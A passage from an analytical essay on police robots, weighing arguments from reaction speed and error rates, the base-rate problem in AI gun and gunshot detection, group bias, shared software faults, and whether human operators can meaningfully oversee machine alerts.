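If an officer is standing in the open, ten feet from the man, the operator still can't help, because the officer would react sooner than the operator. A fast machine might save him, so all three premises can be true in this case. But the police could have sent the robot in while the officer stayed behind a wall. The timeline supports autonomous force only when the officer could not have stayed out of the line of fire, for example because the man surprised him in a corridor.

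A hostage has no such choice. If the hostage-taker's gun points at the floor, he needs about 0.38 seconds to raise it and fire. A fast machine could act within that time, but it would have to hit him and miss her. If he already holds the gun to her head, he only has to move his finger, which took officers about 0.08 seconds. Even the fastest machine in the table would be too late, so it could save her only by predicting that he is about to shoot and firing before he moves. In a siege, a human commander usually has minutes or hours to make that prediction, so a machine's faster reactions are no reason to leave it to software.

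In a hostage case, then, speed favours the robot only when the hostage-taker hasn't yet aimed, the robot has a clear shot, and its weapon acts quickly. Even then, whether it may fire without an operator also depends on how reliably its software recognises a gun and on the wider objections to letting a machine decide to use force.

### Earlier police choices

James Fyfe, a criminologist and former New York police lieutenant, argued in "The Split-Second Syndrome and Other Determinants of Police Violence" (1986) that many split-second crises result from earlier police choices. Officers who rush in without information, or who leave cover, lose time they later need. If their superiors examine only the last instant, they excuse those choices and other officers go on making them. Felix's jump onto the doorsill is a later example of such a choice, because without it he would not have been clinging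 to a moving car.

Other work on police violence supports looking at what happens before the split-second decision. *Violent Police-Citizen Encounter* identifies four stages at which decisions by police or citizens may lead to violence, starting with what they expect before they meet. *Guiding Principles On Use of Force*, a guide for police departments, promotes the formula "Distance + cover = time". Garrett and Stoughton (2017) want courts to use research on police tactics when deciding whether force was constitutional.

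Some police writers reject this. An article in Police1 complains that judging officers by the danger they created is second-guessing, as if they should have predicted the outcome and avoided it. The complaint is partly fair for an officer on a dark street, since a bad outcome makes the earlier mistake look more obvious than it was. It applies much less to a robot programme, because a department chooses the radio link, the number of robots per operator and the rules about where officers stand weeks or months before any emergency, when the person making those choices is not under threat.

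Fyfe's objection shows that the argument from speed rests on an unstated assumption that the police could not have gained time some other way. This is sometimes true, as when a gunman opens fire in a shopping centre, because he created the emergency himself and the police can't slow it down by keeping their distance. But a department that cites speed as its reason for an autonomous weapon should first have to show that distance, cover, better information or a second operator would not have been enough.

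### What the dispatcher says

Better information can make a large difference to split-second decisions. Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested how a dispatcher's message affects officers' decisions to shoot. *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) describes the experiment, and Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* gives more detail about its design.

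About 300 serving officers from 18 agencies in two US states took part. Each stood alone with a laser pistol in front of a simulator screen and heard a report of a possible trespasser, a man walking around a house and peering in at the windows. A control group of 100 officers heard nothing more. Taylor randomly assigned the others to hear an update, either that the man appeared to be holding a gun or that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone.

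All the officers then saw a man facing them with his hand in his jacket pocket. About half saw him quickly pull out a phone and point it as if to film them. The rest saw him pull out a handgun and point it as if to shoot.

| What the dispatcher added | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% |
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% |

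The officers who saw the handgun all fired, whatever the dispatcher had said. Taylor noticed, however, that officers who expected a phone fired much later, so a false report of a phone could get an officer killed.

Only about 50 officers in each group saw the phone, so the 34-point gap between a false report of a gun and no update has a margin of error of roughly 18 points. The gap is still too large to be due to chance. The percentages are a poor guide to real calls because the officers couldn't take cover, step back or ask a question. The comparison between the groups is more reliable because Taylor assigned the messages at random.

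Taylor attributes the errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an expectation and ignore what doesn't. He rejects the idea that officers always err on the side of their own safety, because the correct message about the phone made them much less likely to shoot. He taught for Force Science, the police-training organisation whose newsletter Police1 reprinted, so he may be inclined to look for explanations sympathetic to officers. But he advises police to use tactics that give officers more time to look, which is close to Fyfe's advice.

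### Does a robot remove the haste?

A robot can remove the need to rush if it arrives well before anyone is in danger. If a drone and a ground unit went to the same life-threatening call at Chula Vista's average speeds, the drone's operator would have 2.4 minutes to look at the man's hands before officers arrived, and the officers could watch the video on the way.

A drone could also give officers a better option in a case like *Barnes*. In a separate opinion that three other justices joined, Justice Kavanaugh listed what an officer can do when a driver pulls away from a traffic stop: let him go, chase him, shoot at the tyres, or try to stop the car by jumping on or reaching in. He thought none of these was safe, and noted that police chases reportedly killed more than 500 bystanders from 2017 through 2022. He objected to letting the driver go partly because the police might not find him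 again. A drone that followed the car would weaken this objection without an officer having to shoot or jump on the car. It wouldn't address Kavanaugh's other concerns, that the driver might hurt someone in the meantime and that more drivers would flee if they knew officers would hold back.

In other cases, using a robot means that the operator in the control room has to rush instead of the officers on the street. If officers are 20 seconds away, the operator has to interpret the drone's picture quickly. If software labels the object instead, officers receive the label much as they received the dispatcher's update in Taylor's experiment, and a wrong label could have the same effect.

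Taylor's figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate such a label would have to be. Suppose the man is holding a phone, and the system always sends officers either "phone" or "gun". If the system is right in a proportion *p* of these cases, 6*p* + 62(1 − *p*) percent of officers wrongly shoot. This equals the control group's 28% when *p* is about 0.61, so a system that recognised fewer than about six phones in ten would cause more wrongful shootings than sending no message. The real threshold may differ, because officers may trust software more or less than they trust a dispatcher. The estimate also leaves out armed men whom the system reports as holding phones.

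Moving the decision to the control room is usually still an improvement. Twenty seconds is about 50 times as long as the officers in the classroom experiment took to react, and an operator in no danger can report that he can't see the man's hands. Software should also be able to report this, because if it can only answer "gun" or "phone", it will sometimes guess.

A robot can also force a split-second decision that officers would not otherwise face. For example, a frightened man may be sitting alone in a room with a gun on his knees. If the police send a robot through the door, he may raise the gun at it, and an officer standing behind the robot then has about 0.4 seconds to respond. Both the officer and the man would have been safer if the police had kept the officer out of the doorway or left the robot outside.

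### Fast acts that protect and fast acts that harm

The argument from speed is much stronger for acts that protect people and do little harm when they are mistaken. Stopping, retreating, shielding someone and giving a warning might qualify.

Stopping is the easiest action to accept without an operator's approval. A robot that stops because its software mistook a phone for a gun loses a few seconds, and the operator can send it on again. If it had to wait for permission to stop, it could run someone over. Retreating is nearly as safe if the robot checks what is behind it. But a sudden retreat exposes an officer who is using the robot as cover, so officers need a way to hold it in place.

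To shield a hostage or an officer, a robot generally has to be in position before the man in the timeline moves. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, it needs about 0.7 seconds to cover one metre, and by then he has already fired. A human has time to order the robot into position beforehand. Software may still make small adjustments to keep the robot between the man and the person it is protecting.

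The same movement can also confine someone. *Policing Police Robots* describes a hypothetical swarm of small robots that surround a person to keep him from fleeing. This would be detention, a coercive act that needs a human decision no matter how quickly the robots can surround him.

The harm a false warning can do depends on who hears it and what it claims. If a robot mistakenly tells bystanders to get down, it frightens them and perhaps causes minor injuries. If it mistakenly tells arriving officers that a man has a gun, Taylor's results suggest that they become much more likely to shoot him. Sending that kind of message automatically belongs with the harmful acts, even though the robot only transmits a word.

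It would be better for the robot to automatically tell officers to take cover and send them the picture, while a person decides whether to call the object a gun. "Take cover" also implies danger and could make officers quicker to shoot. Taylor didn't test that message, but a department could test it in a simulator before using it.

Makers may also describe a harmful act as a protective one. Isaacs and colleagues report that Axon bought a company whose drones carry a "sound distraction system", which can set off five bangs of 165 decibels. Each bang has roughly 300 times the sound intensity of a handgun shot, which measures about 140 decibels. Startling a gunman might save a hostage, but the noise could damage the hearing of everyone in the room, and officers outside might mistake it for gunfire and start shooting. A human should therefore decide when to use the system.

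Shooting, shocking, ramming or pinning a person can do lasting harm if the robot is wrong. The hardest case for keeping a human in the loop is a hostage whose captor has not yet aimed, since a faster shot might save her. But a robot that fires by itself at anyone who raises a gun will also sometimes fire at a man holding a phone, including at scenes where there is no hostage. To limit it to hostage cases, someone has to decide beforehand that there is a hostage and that the shot is worth the risk to her, and then give the robot permission to fire. The software would still have to recognise when the captor raises his gun, so speed alone can't justify giving that permission.

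## Error rates

According to the performance argument for police robots, police should let a robot do a task alone if it makes fewer mistakes than an officer, because fewer people will suffer. On this view, anyone who would still require a human decision has to explain why the extra mistakes are worth accepting.

The Observer essay compares police robots with self-driving cars, whose makers, it says, had to show regulators that their cars had fewer accidents than human drivers over the same distance. It would require a robot allowed to use force to perform several times better than a human officer on every key measure, in real conditions rather than in the laboratory.

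Even a wide margin between a robot's error rate and an officer's doesn't help if the comparison is faulty. The comparison assumes that both rates have been measured, that the robot and the officer make the same kinds of mistake, that no group fares much worse than the average, and that no single fault will appear in every robot at once.

### Different mistakes

A false positive is an alarm or action where there was no threat or offence, and a false negative is a missed threat or offence. A single error rate counts both. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters an officer misses 10 guns and searches 10 unarmed people, while a robot misses 12 guns and searches no unarmed people. The robot makes 12 errors to the officer's 20, but it misses two more guns. Whether the robot is better depends on how bad a missed gun is compared with a needless search, which error rates don't measure.

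Machines also make mistakes that an officer at the scene probably wouldn't. In December 2025, detection software at a Florida middle school mistook a student's clarinet for a gun and triggered a lockdown, according to OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025).

The relevant error rate for a patrol robot covers the whole task, including whatever happens behind the robot or around a corner. In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria and killed another student. The school's cameras ran Omnilert's gun-detection software, but the school got no warning. *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (Undark, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the student had not brandished the gun in view of a camera running the software. By that account, the software misread nothing,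 so an error rate that counted only misreadings would leave out this failure.

The performance argument is based on mistakes per decision, but a robot may make far more decisions than an officer. An officer who wrongly suspects 2% of the 200 people she looks at closely in a shift makes four mistakes. A robot with half her error rate makes 100 if it scans 10,000 people.

### Five guns among 10,000 people

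The following numbers are invented. A robot scans 10,000 people on their way into a stadium. Five of them carry illegal guns, and for simplicity nobody carries a legal one. The robot detects 95% of guns and wrongly flags 1% of people without guns.

- True alarms: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75, or about 5.
- False alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95, or about 100.

Only about one flagged person in 22 has a gun, because the base rate (the share of people examined who are armed) is low. Unarmed people outnumber armed ones here by about 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. The manufacturer could truthfully say that the robot clears 99% of unarmed people, even though 95% of its alarms are wrong.

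If police used the same robot in a place where 500 people in 10,000 carried illegal guns, it would give 475 true alarms and 95 false ones, so five alarms in six would be correct.

In 2024, New York City police tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations over 30 days. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gives the police department's totals of 2,749 scans and 118 false positives, a rate of 4.29%. The scanners found 12 knives (City & State, 2024) and no guns. If each knife set off one alarm, about one alarm in 11 was for a weapon. The department didn't say how many riders had refused a scan or how long each screening took.

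The number of false alarms a city can tolerate depends on what happens after an alarm. The table uses the same invented stadium and 95% detection rate as before. The second column is a value judgment, since US courts have not set a percentage for reasonable suspicion.

| What an alarm leads to | Alarms that must be right | False alarms allowed per 10,000 people | Highest tolerable false-positive rate |
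|---|---|---|---|
| A second look at the picture | 1 in 22 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| A stop | 1 in 4 | 14 | 1 in 700 |
| Force | 99 in 100 | 0.05 | 1 in 210,000 |

An operator who spent 30 seconds on each picture could review all 105 alarms in under an hour, and the people pictured would never know. If every alarm led to a stop, the robot would detain 100 innocent people to find five guns. Its false-positive rate would have to fall about 2,100-fold if every alarm led to force.

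Review by an operator can also make a stop easier to justify. If the operator dismissed 90 of the 100 false alarms and none of the true ones, a third of the 15 people still flagged would be armed. This depends on whether operators catch the false alarms. The department could instead set the software to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but the software would then miss more guns.

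### How many trials a low rate needs

If a robot completes *n* independent trials without a false alarm, one can say with 95% confidence that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a robot with a false-alarm rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of producing no false alarms in *n* trials, and that chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim that the rate is under 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials without a false alarm, and supporting a claim of under 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

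By this rule, the stop in the table requires about 2,100 trials without a false alarm, and force requires about 630,000. A robot that meets the claim can still fail the test by chance. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the claimed rate of 1 in 10,000, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a false alarm. A longer test can allow for this by permitting one false alarm, which raises the number of trials for the same claim to about 47,000.

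The trials have to resemble the robot's real work. Thirty thousand walks through a bright corridor by the same 100 volunteers are weak evidence of how often the software will make mistakes with wet coats, pushchairs and umbrellas outside a stadium at night. The walks also aren't independent, because if the software misreads one volunteer's belt buckle, it will probably do so every time he passes. A maker can easily run millions of recorded images through the software, but recordings don't show how people react to the robot itself.

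Missed guns are even harder to measure in the field, since armed people are rare and don't report themselves. Applied to the New York trial, the rule shows that fewer than about one scanned rider in 900 carried a gun that the machines could detect, but it gives no estimate of how many guns they missed. To measure that, testers have to send people carrying guns through the machines.

### How often officers are wrong

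Error rates for human officers, which a robot's would be compared with, are surprisingly hard to find. Shooting accuracy is among the best documented. RAND Corporation researchers who reviewed New York police shootings from 1998 to 2006 found that officers hit the target with 18% of their shots in gunfights, and with 30% when nobody shot back. A robot with a steady arm could probably shoot more accurately. But accurate aim helps only when the decision to shoot is right. When an officer mistakes a phone for a gun, a miss saves the person's life, so a robot that shot better but judged no better would kill more of the people it shot at by mistake.

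Decisions to shoot are harder to study in the field, because nobody records most of the occasions when an officer correctly holds fire. Researchers use simulators instead, but the results vary widely. In Taylor's experiment, described earlier, between 6% and 62% of officers shot a man holding a phone, depending on what the dispatcher had told them. These results therefore don't provide a single human error rate to compare with a robot's. A fair test would give the officer and the robot the same information, and it would be the best the department could supply.

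Weapons searches offer a better comparison with the stadium robot. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal court examined 4.4 million stops by New York police between 2004 and 2012. Officers frisked people in about half of the stops and found a weapon in 1.5% of the frisks, or one in 67. The hypothetical robot, 95% of whose alarms are false, would be right about three times as often. This is the most persuasive form of the performance argument, and anyone who objects to the robot's 100 false alarms should object at least as much to those frisks. But the court held that the city's stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional. The robot's stops wouldn't be lawful just because they were more accurate than an unlawful practice, although they would reduce the harm if police actually used them to replace those frisks.

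### Gun detection in Baltimore County

A patrol robot could carry the same kind of software that now searches school camera footage for guns. According to Undark, there appear to be no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapon detectors work. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who has studied the technology, told the magazine that the algorithms work well scientifically, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

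Makers' claims are a poor substitute for evidence of error rates. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised its scanners' ability to detect weapons, and a settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims. The commission cited a school in Utica, New York, where a student carried a hunting knife through the scanners and later, according to police, stabbed a classmate.

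On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun detection software raised an alarm about a 16-year-old student holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police drew their guns, handcuffed him and searched him. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, the principal reported it anyway 11 minutes later, and the first officer arrived at 7:23 p.m., 19 minutes after the alarm. Weeks later, county police searched Parkville High School after another Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

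A company spokesperson blamed the Kenwood alarm on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. But the state's inspector general for education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, The Baltimore Banner reported. Without agreement on the cause, it is hard to tell which other students the software might mistake for gunmen.

The inspector general also found that the system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. Some of the rest may have shown real guns that needed no response, such as a police officer's own, so the share of false alarms is not exactly 99%. The result is still much like the stadium case. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, while the school district says "over 7,000". If "thousands" meant 5,000 alerts, there would be about one alert for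 every two of the 9,500 cameras in roughly two years, so each camera is very rarely wrong even though nearly all the alerts required no call to the police.

### Gunshot detection

Microphones that detect gunfire have the longest record of machines sending police to a possible threat, although they are not robots. The main American system is ShotSpotter, owned by SoundThinking, and accounts of its accuracy differ sharply.

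The *ShotSpotter 2022 Accuracy Study* (2022), which ShotSpotter commissioned from Edgeworth Economics, gives a favourable accuracy estimate of 97.69% for 2019 to 2021. Police reported false alarms for only 0.36% of alerts. The study counted only errors that police departments reported, so if officers found nothing and nobody told ShotSpotter, the alert didn't count as an error.

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, has an unfavourable error rate in audits that count the alerts police could confirm. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that, under its contract, the city judged ShotSpotter by the shootings it missed and didn't measure how many alerts led to confirmed shootings. In the eight months that the auditors sampled from 2022 and 2023, police could not confirm 80% to 92% of alerts, according to ASIS International,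 an association of security professionals.

Critics often call such figures false-positive rates. Tuccille (2026), in *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them*, quotes a policy report that does so for several major cities. But an unconfirmed alert may still be a real gunshot. Officers miss shell casings in the dark, revolvers don't eject any, and some shooters pick theirs up. Mares, Murphy and Maier, two of whom work for the St. Louis police, stress this point in *FY21 - SPI ShotSpotter Expansion Evaluation*, a study of 68,010 alerts in St. Louis from January 2021 to September 2025. They conclude that the system produces few false positives, but this doesn't follow, because a low confirmation rate could mean either that officers missed a lot of evidence or that there was often no gunshot.

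About 13% of ShotSpotter incidents (6,775 of 50,371) yielded evidence of gunfire. The main reported figure, about 28%, is wrong because it adds two percentages with different denominators: 6.08% of the 50,371 incidents led to a crime report at first, and 22.20% of 16,729 follow-up investigations found evidence later. Police followed up only a minority of the alerts, so 28% might be a fair estimate of what they would have found by investigating every one, if the rest were equally promising.

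SoundThinking (2026) counted 200,876 published gunshot alerts nationwide in 2025. Police answered about 700 false alarms that year if 0.36% of the alerts were false, and about 160,000 if 80% were. Although cities have used gunshot detection systems for more than two decades, a department that wanted to let a robot act on the alerts without a human would have no reliable error rate to use.

San Jose, California, did better by sorting alerts from a competing system, made by Flock Safety, into three groups. In the first four months of a 2023 pilot, the city confirmed 50% of 123 alerts as gunfire and 34% as false, and could not classify the rest. After Flock recalibrated its sensors that July, the figures were 81% confirmed, 7% false and 12% undetermined, according to Northeastern University's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling*. The pilot was small, but it shows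 that a city can separate false alerts from those it cannot classify.

People can disagree even about how many useful results a system produces. Ramjee and Wong (2026), in *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech*, found that only two of 5,853 alerts in Detroit between 2018 and 2022 led to an arrest, though police recovered a gun after 13.63% of the alerts. Their study is still under peer review. The city's police chief has reportedly given two different figures for the arrests the system led to in 2025, 78 and 256.

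Two of the cities allow a comparison with people, namely those who call 911 to report shots:

| Share leading to a police report | ShotSpotter alert alone | 911 call alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fayetteville, North Carolina: any incident report | 17.8% | 18.0% | 49.1% |
| Fayetteville: matched to a recorded crime against a person | 1.5% | 5.8% | 13.2% |
| St. Louis: crime report after a "shots fired" call or alert | 4.2% | 6.3% | 17.4% |

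The Fayetteville figures come from Gettleman and Kendall (2025), *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation*, and the St. Louis figures from Mares and colleagues. Per alert, ShotSpotter did no better than reports from the public on any of the three measures, and did worse on two. But it reported far more incidents. In St. Louis, 46,700 came from ShotSpotter alone and 8,899 from "shots fired" calls alone. Gettleman and Kendall warn that their data can't establish the system's true accuracy, and that incidents with both kinds of report may simply be more serious. Still, the last column suggests that a robot should respond faster and more strongly when a person has independently backed up a ShotSpotter alert than when it has the alert alone.

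The system also misses gunfire. In selected zones of St. Louis, 94 of 144 outdoor gun homicides matched an alert. Another search found that 19 of the 144 matched a sound the system had picked up and dismissed. If the company had set a lower threshold, police might have heard about some of those killings sooner, but they would also have been alerted to some of the other 168,554 sounds the system dismissed over the whole period.

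There is less evidence on the error rates of patrol robots than on those of either technology. The city trials described earlier counted arrests, complaints and crime reports, which can't be used to calculate an error rate to compare with a guard's.

### Who bears the errors

A low average error rate can hide a high rate for a minority. Suppose officers wrongly flag 1.5% of the people they watch, while a robot wrongly flags 0.5% of 9,000 people and 5.5% of another 1,000, whose clothing or skin colour its software handles badly. The robot's average is 1%, which is lower than the officers'.

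| | Flagged wrongly by officers | Flagged wrongly by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (9,000) | 135 | 45 |
| Smaller group (1,000) | 15 | 55 |
| Total | 150 | 100 |

The robot makes 50 fewer mistakes overall but nearly quadruples the mistakes in the smaller group. Choosing it for the lower total is hard to defend to that group, whose members would face more mistakes while only others benefited. The department could instead leave the decision to officers until the robot makes fewer mistakes than they do in the group it treats worst. This would require more testing, because the rule of three would apply to each group separately. Supporting a claim of an error rate under 1 in 10,000 for each of four groups takes 30,000 error-free trials per group.

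In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that many wrongly matched pairs of Asian or African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white faces. In database searches, which police use to identify suspects, the algorithms with the smallest gaps between groups were also among the most accurate. These results are old for this technology, so a department should ask for a recent test of the exact version it would use.

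Isaacs and colleagues name algorithmic bias as one of the main risks of police robots, and the family of the Kenwood student, who is Black, suspects it in his case. The Baltimore Banner reports that the inspector general found no bias, on the grounds that the software looks only at objects and doesn't consider race or gender. This doesn't rule out bias, because software that never receives a person's race can still make more errors with some people, for instance if a dark object is harder to make out against dark skin in poor light. To test for this, the school district would have to compare how often students of each race triggered false alarms, relative to how often the cameras saw them. The student's grandfather also questioned the human response, doubting that the principal would have reported white students.

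Race also affects the decisions of police officers, the baseline for judging a robot. In *Across the Thin Blue Line*, Correll and colleagues (2007) had police and civilians play a video game in which they decided whether to shoot armed and unarmed men, some Black and some white. Officers made fewer errors than civilians, and race affected how quickly officers responded more than which men they shot. Real encounters involve more fear and less clarity than a game, so this doesn't establish that officers treat people equally in the street. A robot with a small, known racial gap in its error rates might do better than officers.

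Errors can also vary by neighbourhood. When St. Louis police followed up ShotSpotter alerts, they found evidence in 33% of cases in the Ville zone and 8% on the city's South Side. Differences in how hard officers searched could explain part of this gap. But on these figures, a patrol robot that treated all alerts alike would have much weaker grounds for approaching people on the South Side than in the Ville.

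### The same fault in every robot

Robots that share software may make the same mistake at the same time, which human officers usually don't. Suppose 100 robots each have a 1% chance of making a wrongful stop on any day. If their mistakes are independent, the city gets an average of one wrongful stop a day, and the chance of ten or more on a given day is less than one in ten million. If instead a shared fault affects all of them on one day in 100, the error rate is the same, but on that day the robots wrongly stop 100 people.

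Self-driving cars that run the same software can make the same error. In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart because their software wrongly predicted how the truck would move while being towed at an odd angle. Two human drivers might also have hit the truck, but for separate reasons. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars.

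Shared data can spread a fault, just as shared code can. In 2026 Roanoke, Virginia, cancelled its gunshot detectors after installers put 30 of the first 41 in the wrong places. Tuccille reports that staff had mistyped addresses, more than once entering "Grange Ave." for "Orange Ave.", and that crews worked from a list the city council had never approved. If a fleet of patrol robots relied on a list of closed areas with similar errors, the robots would challenge people in places where they had a right to be.

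A single correction to a shared system reaches every machine, faster than any police academy could retrain a whole force. In San Jose, confirmed false alarms fell from 34% to 7% after Flock's recalibration. But the next update could increase errors just as quickly. A department should therefore install each new version on a few robots first, keep the old one ready, and be able to suspend the affected function across the whole fleet within minutes. If the city depends on the robots' work, it also needs enough officers to take over.

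### Should a certificate be enough?

*Florida v. Harris* (2013), the drug-dog case, offers a model for trusting a detector that nobody can question. In 2006, Wheetley, a sheriff's officer, stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired number plate and saw that Harris was shaking and had an open can of beer. Wheetley's dog, Aldo, alerted at the driver's door. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo had learned to detect, but he found 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for methamphetamine. At a second stop, while Harris was on bail, Aldo alerted again, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

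Florida's highest court held that police could not rely on a dog without field records showing how often it had alerted wrongly. Wheetley, the officer in the case, had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Kagan wrote that field records mislead in both directions. If a dog misses drugs, the officer doesn't search and never learns of the mistake. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may be well hidden or may have left a smell behind. In a controlled test, the testers know where the drugs are.

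A court may therefore presume that an alert by a certified or recently trained dog provides probable cause. A defendant can challenge this presumption by arguing that the test was too lax, citing the dog's record in the field, or arguing that the dog was working in unfamiliar conditions. EPIC, a privacy group, had asked the Court to insist on research, testing and data about reliability (*"Sniff up to snuff," says Supreme Court in Drug-detecting Dog Case*, 2013).

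Kagan's point about field records applies well to machines, and Mares and colleagues make the same point about unconfirmed gunshots. A new robot, like a new dog, also has no field record. Even so, police can learn less from a robot's certificate than from Aldo's.

The main reason is the base rate. Wheetley brought Aldo to one truck, whose driver was already behaving suspiciously. A robot that scans a crowd mostly scans people whom nobody has reason to suspect. Even if a certificate correctly states that a robot detects 95% of guns and wrongly flags 1% of other people, the robot's alarms could be right five times in six at one entrance and one time in 22 at another, depending on what share of people there carry guns. The Court requires a "fair probability" of finding evidence, which the certificate alone can't establish.

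A test's results also depend on which alerts count as correct. The Court counted a dog's response to leftover drug odour as correct, because dogs detect the smell of drugs rather than the drugs themselves. Gun-detection companies can similarly count an alert as correct if the object is shaped like a gun. ZeroEyes, one of Omnilert's competitors, told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". An alert for a toy gun may count as a success for the software, but it is a dangerous mistake if it brings armed officers to a child holding the toy.

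Aldo's certificate had expired, but he and Wheetley trained for four hours every week. A software update can change a robot overnight, so its certificate should name the version tested and expire when the maker changes anything that affects detection.

Field records are also much easier to collect from a robot. It can automatically log every alarm, including those that led to nothing, and people can check a stored sample of the scenes in which it raised none. Police can get around the problem Kagan identified, too. If plain-clothes officers carried unloaded guns past the robots on ordinary days, with a supervisor watching and without telling the operators, the department would know the right answer in real conditions. Until the robot had built up such a record, its alarms could lead only to a second look.

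A certificate based on realistic tests is enough for alarms that lead only to a second look. Before an alarm alone can justify a stop, the department should also have field records from similar places, with separate results for the groups most likely to suffer from errors. On the invented figures above, a robot would need about 630,000 trials without an error before it could use force, and no police robot has a record close to that.

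## Whether human oversight works and who answers for harm

Most proposals for police robots rely on a human operator to catch the robot's mistakes before they harm the public. People also tend to expect the operator to take the blame for any mistake that gets through. If operators can't reliably catch mistakes, the public is less safe than it seems, and blaming the operators is hard to defend.

### What approval has to involve

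Suppose a patrol robot flags a man in a car park. An operator across town sees a still picture, the words "suspicious behaviour" and a button that approves a stop. If he presses it, a human was in the loop, but he had almost nothing to base his decision on except the robot's conclusion.

An operator's approval counts as control only if he has information to check the robot's conclusion, such as the last few minutes of video and how often similar alerts have been wrong. He also needs time to review that information, the competence to recognise a bad alert, and the authority to refuse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, say that overseers can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have the power to take it. They warn that giving people responsibility without this power creates an illusion of human control.

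Formal authority to override the machine may not be enough. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), using that authority must not hurt an operator's career. It would if a police department ranked its operators by how many alerts they cleared in an hour. Approving every decision individually also tends to become rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows.

For human oversight to work, a person's refusal also has to stop the action. In the false alarm at Kenwood High School, safety staff cancelled the alert, but police still responded.

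A department can check whether its operators refuse false alerts by comparing how often they approve correct and false ones. An operator who approves 98% of correct alerts and 97% of false ones adds almost nothing, while one who approves 98% of correct alerts and 10% of false ones removes most of the mistakes. The department can't distinguish them by overall refusal rate alone, because an operator who rarely refuses may be inattentive or may have a machine that sends few false alerts.

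Joh argues in *Policing Police Robots* that a human in the loop "may mean little" if the robot's reasons are opaque to him. How much this matters depends on what the operator can check without knowing the reasons. If software labels an object a handgun, the operator can check the label by looking at the object, provided the picture is clear. But if the software gives a man a high risk score because he resembles past offenders, the operator may have nothing on the screen to check it against, which makes an opaque risk score a much weaker basis for approval than an opaque object label.

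### When a machine disagrees with a person

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested what people do when a robot contradicts them about a threat. Participants saw eight aerial photographs, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

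Each participant did this 12 times without learning whether any answer was right. The robot disagreed with them half the time. It had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its advice was random.

| | Students in a laboratory (135) | Online participants (423) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
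| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

Given their beliefs, it was reasonable for participants to follow the robot. They were unsure of their own answers, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They also had little chance of discovering that it was guessing. If their mistakes were independent, a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72% of the time in about 32% of cases (0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90). That is about four disagreements in 12, but six or more would occur about one time in six. An operator therefore needs the machine's recorded results, because his impression after a dozen cases is unreliable.

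The percentages don't carry over directly to the police. The participants weren't trained operators, and they couldn't look at the photograph's symbol again, whereas a drone operator can often zoom in or replay the video. But an operator who sees a blurred hand at night may be just as unsure as the participants were. Those who changed their minds had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who didn't.

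Dutch police officers gave more weight to their own judgement. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 officers up to three written scenarios in which they had to help close off the area around a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing. A mock system recommended one of two positions. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which position would fit professional judgement. In the robbery, for example, it was the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually flee that way in fast cars. They randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected position and whether it explained its advice.

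Across 294 responses, officers trusted advice more when it matched their expectations. Their average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 was about 5.3 for matching advice and between 4.7 and 5.0 otherwise. Explanations had no statistically significant effect. Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it.

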